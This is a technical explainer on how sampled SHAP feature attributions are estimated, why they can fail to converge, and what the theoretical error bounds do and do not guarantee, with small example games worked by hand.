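# When sampled SHAP values fail to converge, and how to tell whether an explanation can be trusted

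## What a SHAP value is and how sampling estimates it

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine learning model. It gives each input feature a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the model's average output. Suppose a credit model gives one applicant a 73 per cent chance of repaying a loan, against an average of 60 per cent. SHAP divides the 13-point difference among income, age, existing debt and the model's other inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. The rule for dividing the difference comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players.

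Each feature has exactly one correct SHAP value for a given model, input and treatment of missing features. For most models, the computation needed for exact values doubles with every added feature, so the software estimates them from a random sample of feature combinations. A poor set of estimates looks like a good one because both have a bar for every feature and add up to the correct total.

### Turning a model into a game

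Shapley's rule needs to know what every possible team of players would achieve. A model accepts only complete inputs, so someone has to decide what it outputs when some of the features are missing. A *coalition* is a subset $S$ of the features that keep their values from the input in question, while the other features count as absent. The *value function* $v(S)$ assigns a model output to each coalition. The usual recipe takes a set $E$ of *background data*, typically rows of the training set. It copies the absent features' values from each row in turn, runs the model $f$ on the resulting hybrid inputs and averages:

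$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x' \in E} f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $x_S$ contains the present features' own values, and $x'_{\bar S}$ contains the values borrowed for the absent features. With no features present, $v(\emptyset)$ is the baseline, the mean output over the background rows. With all features $D$ present, $v(D)$ is the prediction being explained. The background rows are part of the definition of a SHAP value, so choosing different rows changes the exact values as well as the estimates.

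When feature $i$ joins a coalition, the change $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is its *marginal contribution*. This depends on which features are already there: a high income may barely move the credit model until the applicant's debts are also known. The *Shapley value* removes the dependence by averaging over all the orders in which the $d$ features can join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

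The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

All $2^d$ coalitions have positive weight in this sum, so software that can only query the model must evaluate every one to determine the SHAP value exactly. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and thirty have more than a billion. The common version of NHANES, a health survey often used to test these methods, has 79 features, or about $6 \times 10^{23}$ coalitions. Each coalition value requires one model evaluation per background row.

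*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that use the internal structure of linear models and ensembles of decision trees to compute the sum exactly without visiting every coalition. For other models with more than a couple of dozen features, sampling is the normal method.

### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), by Castro, Gómez and Tejada, is an early source for the idea.

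The procedure draws a random order of the features and starts from the empty coalition. It adds the features one at a time, computes $v$ after each addition, and records the change as that feature's marginal contribution. It repeats this with new random orders and averages each feature's marginal contributions. Each order includes $d+1$ coalitions, but the empty and full coalitions are the same every time, so each extra order requires only $d-1$ new coalition values.

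Chen and colleagues also describe a variant that draws separate orders for each feature. It can draw more samples for features whose contributions vary a lot, which helps when many features hardly matter. However, it needs about twice as many coalition values per marginal contribution, because consecutive steps no longer share them.

Two games simple enough to solve by hand show how the sampling behaves. Both have three features, with $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent.

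| Coalition | $v = 10 z_1 z_2 + 2 z_3$ | $v = 12 z_1 z_2 z_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 10 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 12 |

In the game $10 z_1 z_2 + 2 z_3$, features 1 and 2 add 10 only when both are present, and feature 3 always adds 2. Feature 1 contributes 10 when it joins {2} (weight 1/6) or {2, 3} (weight 1/3) and zero otherwise, so its Shapley value is 5. Feature 2 has the same value by symmetry, and the exact Shapley values are (5, 5, 2).

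If we sample only the order 1, 2, 3, adding feature 1 leaves $v$ unchanged, adding feature 2 raises it to 10, and adding feature 3 raises it by another 2, so the estimate is (0, 10, 2). Whichever of features 1 and 2 is added second gets credit for their whole joint effect, and only averaging over many orders splits that credit evenly.

A single order gives a worse estimate for the game $12 z_1 z_2 z_3$. The three features are interchangeable, so the exact SHAP values are (4, 4, 4), but any single order assigns all 12 points to the feature that comes last.

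### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP in the same 2017 paper as SHAP itself. It replaces the average over orders with a regression. The idea is to approximate $v$ by a function that simply adds up one coefficient per present feature, and to choose the coefficients by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

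The fit must satisfy two constraints, $\beta_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and $\sum_i \beta_i = v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, because the kernel $\mu$ is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must be exact there. Among the other coalitions, the kernel gives more weight to those that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

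If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly. We can check this on $10 z_1 z_2 + 2 z_3$. With three features, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, and the sum constraint is $\beta_1+\beta_2+\beta_3 = 12$. After substituting the constraint, the sum of squared errors is $\beta_1^2 + (\beta_1-10)^2 + \beta_2^2 + (\beta_2-10)^2 + 2(\beta_3-2)^2$, which is smallest at the Shapley values, (5, 5, 2).

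The practical version works on a sample. It first computes $v$ for the empty and the full coalition. It then draws $n$ coalitions $z_1,\dots,z_n$, written as vectors of zeros and ones, with probability proportional to $\mu$, and computes $v$ for each. Since the draw already reflects the kernel, every sampled coalition counts equally in the fit. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution in closed form:

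$$\hat\beta = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(D) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

where $\hat A$ is the average of $z_k z_k^\top$ over the sample and $\hat b$ the average of $z_k\,(v(z_k) - v(\emptyset))$. If the budget exceeds the $2^d - 2$ intermediate coalitions, as *RelShap* (2026) points out, KernelSHAP skips the random draw and goes through all of them, which removes the sampling error altogether.

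A small sample can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the draw for $10 z_1 z_2 + 2 z_3$ produces {1} and {2}, both with value 0. The fit sets $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to zero, and the constraint assigns the entire 12 to feature 3. The estimate (0, 0, 12) fits both sampled points exactly, so the error can't be detected from the quality of the fit either.

### Sampling in pairs

Pairing samples is a simple way to improve both estimators. Permutation sampling can run each feature order a second time in reverse, and KernelSHAP can evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of the features that were absent.

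For $10 z_1 z_2 + 2 z_3$, the order 3, 2, 1 gives (10, 0, 2). Averaging this with (0, 10, 2) from the forward order gives the exact answer, (5, 5, 2), from a single pair of orders. KernelSHAP's regression also reaches (5, 5, 2) with just two pairs of complementary coalitions, {1} with {2, 3} and {2} with {1, 3}.

This no longer holds for the game $12 z_1 z_2 z_3$. Adding the features in forward order gives the full 12 to feature 3, and reverse order gives it to feature 1, so the average is (6, 0, 6). A reader who saw these values in a bar chart would conclude that feature 2 is irrelevant, although the whole effect disappears without it. KernelSHAP with the two pairs just mentioned is no more accurate and returns (6, 6, 0).

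According to the SHAP library's documentation, one forward and reverse pass is exact for models with interactions between at most two features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, found no published proof of this and supplied one. They also proved that KernelSHAP is exact for these models when it uses any $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) give the reason in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function splits into an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S) - v(\bar S)]$, which changes sign when a coalition swaps places with its complement, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S) + v(\bar S)]$, which stays the same. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, and paired sampling keeps the even part from affecting the estimate. For $10 z_1 z_2 + 2 z_3$, the odd part is $5z_1 + 5z_2 + 2z_3 - 6$. This is a plain sum with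 the Shapley values as its coefficients, so no interaction is left to average out. A three-way product leaves a three-way term in the odd part, which pairing cannot remove.

Even then, pairing usually reduces the scatter. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) states that this requires the two members of a pair to be negatively correlated, and that the variance is then $1 + \text{correlation}$ times that of independent draws. In $12 z_1 z_2 z_3$, no feature can come last in both an order and its reverse, so the correlation is $-\tfrac12$ and pairing halves the variance for the same number of orders.

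Paired sampling is still a heuristic. Fumagalli and colleagues found that it performed better on all the datasets in their comparison, but they warn that this is not guaranteed. Pairing each coalition with its complement halves the number of independent coalitions in a fixed sampling budget, which by itself raises the variance of a regression.

In the SHAP library, the permutation explainer always runs each feature order forwards and backwards. With $d$ features, each cycle calls the model $2(d+1)$ times on the whole set of background rows, and the older interface defaults to ten cycles. For thirty features and a hundred background rows, that makes 62,000 model evaluations, which cover at most 580 of the roughly one billion intermediate coalitions. Whether 580 is enough depends on how strongly the features interact, which the user normally does not know.

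### Why the correct total is no test

All the estimates so far add up to 12, including the wrong ones. This is the *sum property*, also called efficiency or local accuracy, and it means that a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are correct.

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP both produce estimates that sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$ by construction. In permutation sampling, each feature's contribution starts from the value where the previous one stopped, so the contributions from even a single random order add up to the exact total. KernelSHAP computes $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$ before it samples any coalitions, and constrains its estimates to match this total. The constraint is one equation for $d$ unknowns, so it guarantees only that the errors sum to zero, and individual estimates can still be wrong.

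Mayer and Wüthrich provide a less artificial example with five features. The first two interact only with each other, and the other three interact inside an exponential function. One pair of orders gives the exact values for features 1 and 2, as the theory predicts. For features 3, 4 and 5, the exact values are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, but the estimates are −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34. Feature 4 is estimated at almost two and a half times its true value and wrongly ranks above feature 5. The three estimates still add up to the correct total of 0.27.

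When a method's estimates don't automatically add up to the required total, they can be corrected afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe the standard correction, which spreads the gap between the estimated and required sums evenly over the features. It never moves the estimates further from the true values in Euclidean distance, which is a good reason to apply it. But it also removes evidence of error, because a gap of size $g$ before the correction means that the vector of errors has a length of at least $g/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. A small gap doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since large errors of opposite sign can cancel.

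*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) proves a related theorem about data valuation, where the players are training examples instead of features. The theorem concerns replacing the matrix that a kernel regression needs with a low-rank one that takes less computation. In some cases, the replacement almost always preserves the full-coalition prediction exactly, yet it leaves relative errors that do not shrink in the values of some training examples, and the number of these examples grows as the cube root of the dataset size. These errors come from the approximate matrix rather than from sampling coalitions, but they show that in this setting too, an exact full-coalition prediction does not guarantee accurate individual values.

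The check is still worth running because it catches programming mistakes, such as comparing values computed for log-odds with a predicted probability, but it cannot show whether the sampling budget was large enough.

### Bias, variance and consistency

An estimator's *bias* is the difference between its average estimate over all possible random draws and the exact value. Its *variance* measures how far estimates from single runs scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates approach the exact value as the budget grows without limit.

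Permutation sampling is unbiased and consistent, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. Being unbiased doesn't guarantee that any single run is accurate. For $12 z_1 z_2 z_3$, a random order and its reverse yield (6, 0, 6), (6, 6, 0) or (0, 6, 6) with equal probability. These estimates average to the correct values, (4, 4, 4), but each one is wrong for all three features.

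KernelSHAP is consistent, but its bias is harder to determine because the random matrix $\hat A$ enters the formula through its inverse. Covert and Lee replaced $\hat A$ with its exact expected value, which can be computed in advance, and proved that this version is unbiased. They then ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. Nearly all the error of both versions was variance, and the original's variance was clearly lower, so they recommend the original even though it has not been proved unbiased. Accepting possible bias to reduce total error is a common trade-off. *ShaplEIG* (2026), which chooses coalitions by their expected information instead of at random, also uses a consistent but biased estimator for this reason.

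### Three ways to end up with the wrong number

The simplest failure is sampling too few orders. The estimates would converge to the exact values if the procedure sampled more, as with (6, 0, 6) above.

A regression can also fail because the sampled equations have no unique solution. In the earlier example, $10 z_1 z_2 + 2 z_3$, a fit to only the pair {1} and {2, 3} determines $\beta_1 = 5$ and requires $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = 7$, but any split of the 7 fits equally well. A solver that picks the smallest solution returns (5, 3.5, 3.5), which has the correct total and looks like any other explanation. Mayer and Wüthrich observe that with random draws this has a positive probability at every sample size. They conclude that one cannot properly call the KernelSHAP estimator unbiased, because in those cases there is no well-defined estimate to average. The probability drops quickly, at least in small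 games. With three features it is one in three for two draws and about one in 20,000 for ten. This is mainly a danger when the number of distinct coalitions is close to the number of features. Repeating coalitions already in the sample does not help, because the fit needs new, linearly independent ones.

The remaining failure is that the estimate converges to a different quantity from the one intended, so more samples only make the wrong answer more stable. Sometimes the estimator causes this. Several recent methods fit a flexible surrogate, such as boosted decision trees, to the sampled coalition values and report the surrogate's exact Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues note that if the surrogate cannot represent the true value function, the result may stay wrong even with unlimited samples, unless the method corrects for the residuals.

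Owen sampling is another case. It includes each of the other features with probability $q$ and averages the marginal contributions over a grid of values of $q$. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, show that the published version is biased. The game $12 z_1 z_2 z_3$ makes the reason visible. A feature's expected contribution at level $q$ is $12q^2$, and the average of that over all $q$ between 0 and 1 is 4. The trapezoid rule on a grid of 0, ½ and 1 gives 4.5, however many coalitions the procedure draws at each level. Only a finer grid helps. (The total of 13.5 does give the error away here, provided nobody has applied the even correction first.)

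More often the mismatch lies in the value function. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional expectation, in which the absent features should take values that are plausible given the present ones. To calculate it, they assumed that features are independent, which leads to the background-data recipe above. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that does not use its third feature, which is strongly correlated with the second. The third feature gets a SHAP value of zero under the background-data definition, but the same value as the second feature under the conditional one.

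Both answers are correct Shapley values, but of different games. This matters when someone uses one program to check another. TreeSHAP, the exact method for decision trees, has an interventional version that uses background rows and a path-dependent version that approximates the conditional expectation from the tree's structure. A sampler that uses background rows can converge and still disagree with the path-dependent version, however many samples it draws.

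## What the convergence theorems prove and what they assume

The convergence theorems assume a fixed value function $v$ and describe how far an estimate from a limited number of coalitions can lie from the exact Shapley values of $v$. They don't address whether $v$ is the wrong choice. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP both converge to the exact values as the number of sampled coalitions grows, and regression methods have had error bounds for a finite budget since 2024. The size of the error depends on how the features interact, which nobody can measure exactly without evaluating every coalition.

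### What happens as the sample grows

Permutation sampling is the simpler case, because its estimate is an average of random draws. If a feature's marginal contributions have variance $\sigma^2$, their average over $n$ independent orders has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The typical error is then $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many orders. For large $n$, the error is approximately normal by the central limit theorem.

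Covert and Lee proved that KernelSHAP is consistent for every game with bounded values. As the sample grows, the random matrix $\hat A$ and the random vector $\hat b$ in the regression formula approach their expected values, so the formula's output approaches the exact Shapley values. In their unbiased version, only $\hat b$ is random and the estimate depends on it linearly, so the central limit theorem applies directly and the variance falls as $1/n$. For the original version, they could only conjecture the same rate from experiments, because the formula multiplies the inverse of $\hat A$ by $\hat b$ and both are random.

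Mayer and Wüthrich proved the conjecture. Their result uses the residual

$$r(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,$$

the difference between what a coalition achieves and what its members' Shapley values add up to. Let $Z$ be a coalition drawn from the KernelSHAP distribution, written as zeros and ones, and let $x$ be the vector with entries $Z_i - Z_d$ for the first $d-1$ features. The estimates for these features satisfy

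$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\phi_n - \phi) \;\to\; \mathcal N\big(0,\; J^{-1} K J^{-1}\big), \qquad J = \mathbb E[x x^\top], \quad K = \mathbb E[r(Z)^2\, x x^\top].$$

The matrix $J$ depends only on the number of features and the sampling distribution, and the model enters only through $r$. If the features do not interact, every residual is zero and KernelSHAP is exact once the regression has a unique solution. In a large sample, then, all of KernelSHAP's error comes from coalitions that are worth more or less than the sum of their members' SHAP values.

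Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a game with four features. They repeated the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, and the scatter matched the theory even at the smallest size, 256 draws. But four features have only 14 intermediate coalitions, so 256 draws sample each one 18 times on average. In a second test with ten features, 256 pairs of orders already require 4,608 coalition values, while the exact answer needs only 1,022. With 79 features, sampling covers a vanishing fraction of the coalitions, so these two checks provide little evidence of how good the normal approximation is there.

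### Samples without a unique solution

Mayer and Wüthrich observed that a random sample of any size can leave the KernelSHAP regression without a unique solution. This happens when the $n$ sampled vectors $x$ span fewer than $d-1$ dimensions.

The most likely way to fail involves just two features. The regression can only tell them apart if at least one sampled coalition contains one of them without the other. Under the KernelSHAP distribution, a single draw separates a given pair with probability

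$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}},$$

which is 0.28 for 20 features. After 20 draws, an average of 0.25 of the 190 possible pairs remain unseparated. After 40 draws the average is 0.0003. Complements don't help here, since a coalition and its complement separate exactly the same pairs of features. Twenty complementary pairs therefore use up 40 coalition values but determine no more coefficients than 20 single draws.

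When a sample has no unique solution, we can still define an estimate by always choosing the shortest solution with the correct sum. This estimator is biased even for a game without interactions, unless all the Shapley values are equal, because samples with a unique solution give the exact values and the others move the average towards an equal split. The bias vanishes as the sample grows, so the estimator is still consistent and the limit theorem still holds.

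### A worst-case budget

A limit theorem gives no budget that is certain to be large enough. For permutation sampling, Hoeffding's inequality does. It bounds the error of an average of independent draws when the draws lie in a known range. Suppose the marginal contributions lie in a range of width $w$. The probability that at least one of $d$ features has an error of $\varepsilon$ or more after $n$ orders is then at most

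$$2d\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{w^2}\right).$$

For a model that outputs a probability, adding a feature can change the output by anything from −1 to 1, so $w = 2$. To keep the error below 0.05 for all of 20 features with 95 per cent confidence, the bound requires $40\,e^{-0.00125n} \le 0.05$, or about 5,350 orders. Each order needs 19 new coalition values, so the total is roughly 102,000, a tenth of the million or so coalitions of 20 features. With 16 features or fewer, the same guarantee takes more coalition values than computing the Shapley values exactly.

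The number of orders needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and 100 features need about 6,640 orders. The tolerance matters much more, since reducing it from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the number of orders by 25.

Most models are far from the worst case. If the marginal contributions of every feature had a standard deviation of 0.1, the normal approximation would give about 37 orders for the same tolerance and confidence. But the standard deviation is unknown in advance, and an estimate from the orders already sampled may be misleading. Hoeffding's bound avoids the need for an estimate by assuming the worst case, but here it requires nearly 150 times as many orders.

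### Bounds for regression estimators

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) gave a guarantee at a finite budget for their method, Leverage SHAP, which solves the same regression as KernelSHAP but draws coalitions differently. The *leverage score* of a row in a regression measures how much the fit depends on that row. Computing these scores normally means going through all $2^d$ rows, but Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. Sampling by leverage therefore amounts to choosing a coalition size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, KernelSHAP draws coalitions of one feature about five times as often as coalitions of ten, while Leverage SHAP draws both equally often.

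They proved that a budget of order

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

is enough, with probability $1-\delta$, to bring the weighted squared misfit of the estimate within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the misfit of the exact Shapley values. A small misfit is not what a user wants to know about, but in this regression it translates directly into error:

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\, d\, R, \qquad R = \sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{r(S)^2}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

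The residuals $r(S)$ are the same as in the limit theorem. To express the bound relative to the size of the Shapley values, Musco and Witter define a parameter $\gamma$ and obtain

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

In their notation, $\gamma$ is a ratio of two squared lengths, $R$ divided by the variance of the $d$ Shapley values across features. It is zero for a model without interactions and grows as the additive fit gets worse.

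Musco and Witter computed $\gamma$ for 100 predictions on each of four small datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Lower quartile of $\gamma$ | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| California | 8 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error vector is at most a fifth as long as the vector of Shapley values. These figures are encouraging, but they come from boosted trees on at most 12 features, because computing $\gamma$ requires the value of every coalition. Anyone who has all those values can compute the Shapley values exactly and doesn't need the bound. Musco and Witter also constructed games with a chosen $\gamma$, and the errors of Leverage SHAP and of two versions of KernelSHAP all grew with it, so the dependence on $\gamma$ is not just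 a by-product of the proof.

However, $\gamma$ can be large either because the interactions are strong or because the Shapley values are nearly equal, which makes their variance small. The game $10z_1z_2 + 2z_3$ has $\gamma = 8.3$. In the game $12z_1z_2z_3$, all the Shapley values are 4, so their variance is zero and $\gamma$ is undefined, although the bound with $R$ still holds.

The constants in the proof are large. For 20 features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, they give about 32,000 complementary pairs, or 64,000 coalition values. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies the term $d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ by five, whereas Hoeffding's bound needs only about a quarter more orders. Like most results of this type, the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of samples must grow than for choosing that number. The released code also differs slightly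 from the procedure in the proof, because it fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter note that their analysis does not strictly cover this version, although they believe the guarantee still holds.

KernelSHAP itself had to wait another year. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, removed the sum constraint by a change of variables, which turned the problem into an ordinary regression and made the awkward ratios of random quantities disappear. To bring the length of the error vector below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, they need a budget of order

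$$\frac{G}{\delta\varepsilon^2} + \eta\log\frac{d}{\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an absolute error, in the units of the model's output. $G$ is a sum of squared residuals, each weighted by its coalition's leverage divided by the probability of drawing that coalition, and $\eta$ is the largest of these ratios. (They write $G$ as $\gamma$, which Musco and Witter use for a different quantity.) $\eta$ is of order $d$ for leverage sampling and $d\log d$ for KernelSHAP's distribution.

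Neither distribution has the smaller error bound in every case. KernelSHAP's bound is at most about $\log d$ times that of Leverage SHAP. It can be smaller by a factor of up to $d/\log d$ when the residuals are concentrated in nearly empty or nearly full coalitions, which KernelSHAP samples more often. Leverage SHAP was more accurate on the datasets Musco and Witter tested, but this is an empirical result for those models and does not follow from the theorems.

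The framework also explains why estimates from Covert and Lee's unbiased version vary more than those from the original regression. The unbiased version's error bound contains the whole value function, where the original's contains only the residuals. Even for a model without interactions, the unbiased version generally has sampling error, while the original regression is exact.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, found that this pattern is general. Many estimators that look unrelated have the same leading error term, a weighted average of $v(S) - h(S)$ over the sampled coalitions, apart from a constant. The function $h$ is whatever the estimator fits to the game, explicitly or implicitly. For unbiased KernelSHAP $h$ is zero, and for ordinary KernelSHAP it is an additive model. The more closely $h$ resembles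 $v$, the more accurate the estimate. They proved that this leading term describes the error well once the number of draws is of order $d$ times a power of $\log d$, which is much closer to real budgets than an infinite limit. Because the constants are unknown, the result still doesn't establish whether, say, 2,000 draws are enough for 79 features.

### Which interactions cause the error

If residuals cause the error, an estimator that also models interactions should do better. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) tested this by adding products of two, three or more features to the KernelSHAP regression and computing the Shapley values of the fitted polynomial. More interaction terms improved the estimates, as long as the budget was large enough to fit them. But when they sampled coalitions in complementary pairs, the two-way terms no longer helped. They proved that, on the same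 pairs, the plain additive regression and the regression with all two-way interactions always return identical SHAP estimates.

The reason lies in what a pair measures. A product of two features satisfies

$$z_i z_j - (1-z_i)(1-z_j) = z_i + z_j - 1.$$

Subtracting the value of a coalition's complement from the value of the coalition turns every two-way interaction into a sum of single-feature terms, so paired sampling is exact for models without higher-order interactions. The PolySHAP theorem shows that, for any game, paired sampling accounts for two-way interactions without adding terms to the regression. The theorem assumes that the sample uniquely determines all the two-way coefficients. A regression that includes the two-way terms has 210 coefficients with 20 features and 5,151 with 101 features.

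In their work on the odd estimator, Fumagalli and colleagues generalised this from two-way interactions to all even orders. They write the value function as a sum of functions $\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$, one for each set $T$ of features, with coefficients $\beta_T$. Swapping a coalition with its complement changes the sign of $\chi_T$ if $T$ has an odd number of members and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The terms that change sign make up the odd part of the game, so they alone determine the Shapley values:

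$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i\\ |T|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

For $12z_1z_2z_3$, the single-feature terms and the three-way term all have the coefficient −1.5. Each feature gets 3 from its own term and 1 from its third of the three-way term, for a total of 4. Paired regression fits the single-feature terms easily. Its error comes from the three-way term and, in larger games, also from terms that combine five, seven or a larger odd number of features.

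A three-way interaction also accounts for the reversal of features 4 and 5 in Mayer and Wüthrich's five-feature example. The errors for features 3, 4 and 5 were −0.44, +0.88 and −0.44. A term $c\,z_3z_4z_5$ should give $c/3$ to each feature, but averaging over an order and its reverse gives $c/2$ to the two outer features and nothing to the middle one. The errors fit this pattern exactly, with $c \approx -2.64$ and feature 4 in the middle.

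A single random pair of orders ranks features 4 and 5 the wrong way round whenever feature 4 stands between the other two, which happens a third of the time. Averaging ten random pairs still gives the wrong ranking in 28 per cent of runs, and averaging a hundred gives it in about 5 per cent. Ten pairs use 80 coalition values, counting repeats, although the game has only 30 intermediate coalitions.

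The total for features 3, 4 and 5 was correct because these features do not interact with features 1 and 2. The overall sum property alone would not guarantee a correct group total. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if the features fall into groups that do not interact with each other, even a single order gives each group its exact total, so errors stay inside the group that causes them. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In the same example, a paired KernelSHAP run with 100 draws put feature 1 at −0.86 instead of −0.82, although features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, because residuals from the other group affect all the regression coefficients.

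The highest order of interaction is a poor guide to how hard a game's Shapley values are to estimate. Consider a parity game, where $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ has an odd number of members and 0 otherwise. Every added feature flips the output, so the marginal contributions are always 1 or −1. With 20 features, a coalition and its complement always have the same value. Averaging the contributions from one order and its reverse therefore gives the exact Shapley values, which are all zero, even though the game has interactions among all 20 features. With 21 features, the reverse order gives every feature the same contribution as the forward order, so it uses half the budget without adding any information.

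Mayer and Wüthrich suggest that a game has no interactions above the second order if paired KernelSHAP returns the same values for every choice of $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions. The parity game with 20 features passes this test even though it has higher-order interactions. The test actually detects whether the odd part of the game is additive, which is the only condition required for paired sampling to be exact.

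For KernelSHAP, the limit theorem shows when pairing reduces variance for the same number of coalition values. Split the residual $r$ into odd and even parts, as with $v$. The matrix $K$ then splits into $K_{\text{odd}} + K_{\text{even}}$, because the mixed terms cancel. Pairing removes $K_{\text{even}}$, but $n$ pairs use $2n$ coalition values, so at an equal budget it also doubles the contribution of $K_{\text{odd}}$. Pairing therefore reduces a feature's variance if the even part contributes more than the odd part. In $12z_1z_2z_3$, the even part contributes nine times as much, so pairing cuts the variance to a fifth. Covert and Lee found a similar condition, which holds for many but not all games, for their unbiased version of KernelSHAP.

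The parameter $\gamma$ does not distinguish even residuals from odd ones. For $10z_1z_2 + 2z_3$, $\gamma$ is 8.3, which suggests a difficult game, but the whole residual is even and two complementary pairs give the exact answer. A high $\gamma$ is therefore a warning for unpaired sampling but may be a false alarm for paired sampling.

The amount of odd interaction in real models has to be measured. In the odd-estimator experiments, one competing method assumed that all interactions among five or more features are zero. It did very well on most of the boosted-tree models but much worse on a language model and a vision transformer. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the interaction strengths directly and confirmed that higher-order interactions remain active in the two neural networks. Errors measured on tree models, where exact values are easy to get, may therefore understate the errors on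 other models.

### Why small relative errors are out of reach

The bounds so far limit either the absolute error or the error of the whole vector of Shapley values. A user might prefer a guarantee that each estimate is within, say, 10 per cent of its true value. In general, no efficient method can provide this unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

Musco and Witter give a short argument. Consider two games: in one, every coalition has the value 0, and in the other, a single unknown coalition has the value 1. The Shapley values are all zero in the first game and nonzero in the second, so a method with a small relative error has to tell the two apart. If it can only query the model, it may need to try practically every coalition, since the exceptional one could always be among those it has not yet tried. If it can read the model's code, the task amounts to finding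 an input that makes a logical circuit output 1, which is a classic NP-complete problem. A polynomial-time solution would mean P = NP. (This does not prove that the running time must be exponential when the code is available.)

The same game shows why this doesn't contradict the positive results. With 20 features and an exceptional coalition of ten, the Shapley values are about $\pm 5\times10^{-7}$. A sampler that never finds the coalition returns zero for every feature. Its relative error is 100 per cent, but its absolute error is negligible for nearly any purpose, and Hoeffding's bound holds by a wide margin. Musco and Witter's bound also holds, because $\gamma$, which is 184,755 in this game, makes it very loose. Making $\varepsilon$ small enough to offset $\gamma$ would take more samples than there are coalitions.

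*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves hardness for a more natural class of models, logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, such as "accept if income is high and debt is low, or if the applicant owns a house and has a steady job". Even when the formula is fully visible and the features are independent, with 0 and 1 equally likely, no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can approximate the SHAP values to any desired relative accuracy unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The paper extends the result to formulas without negation and with at most two conditions in each alternative.

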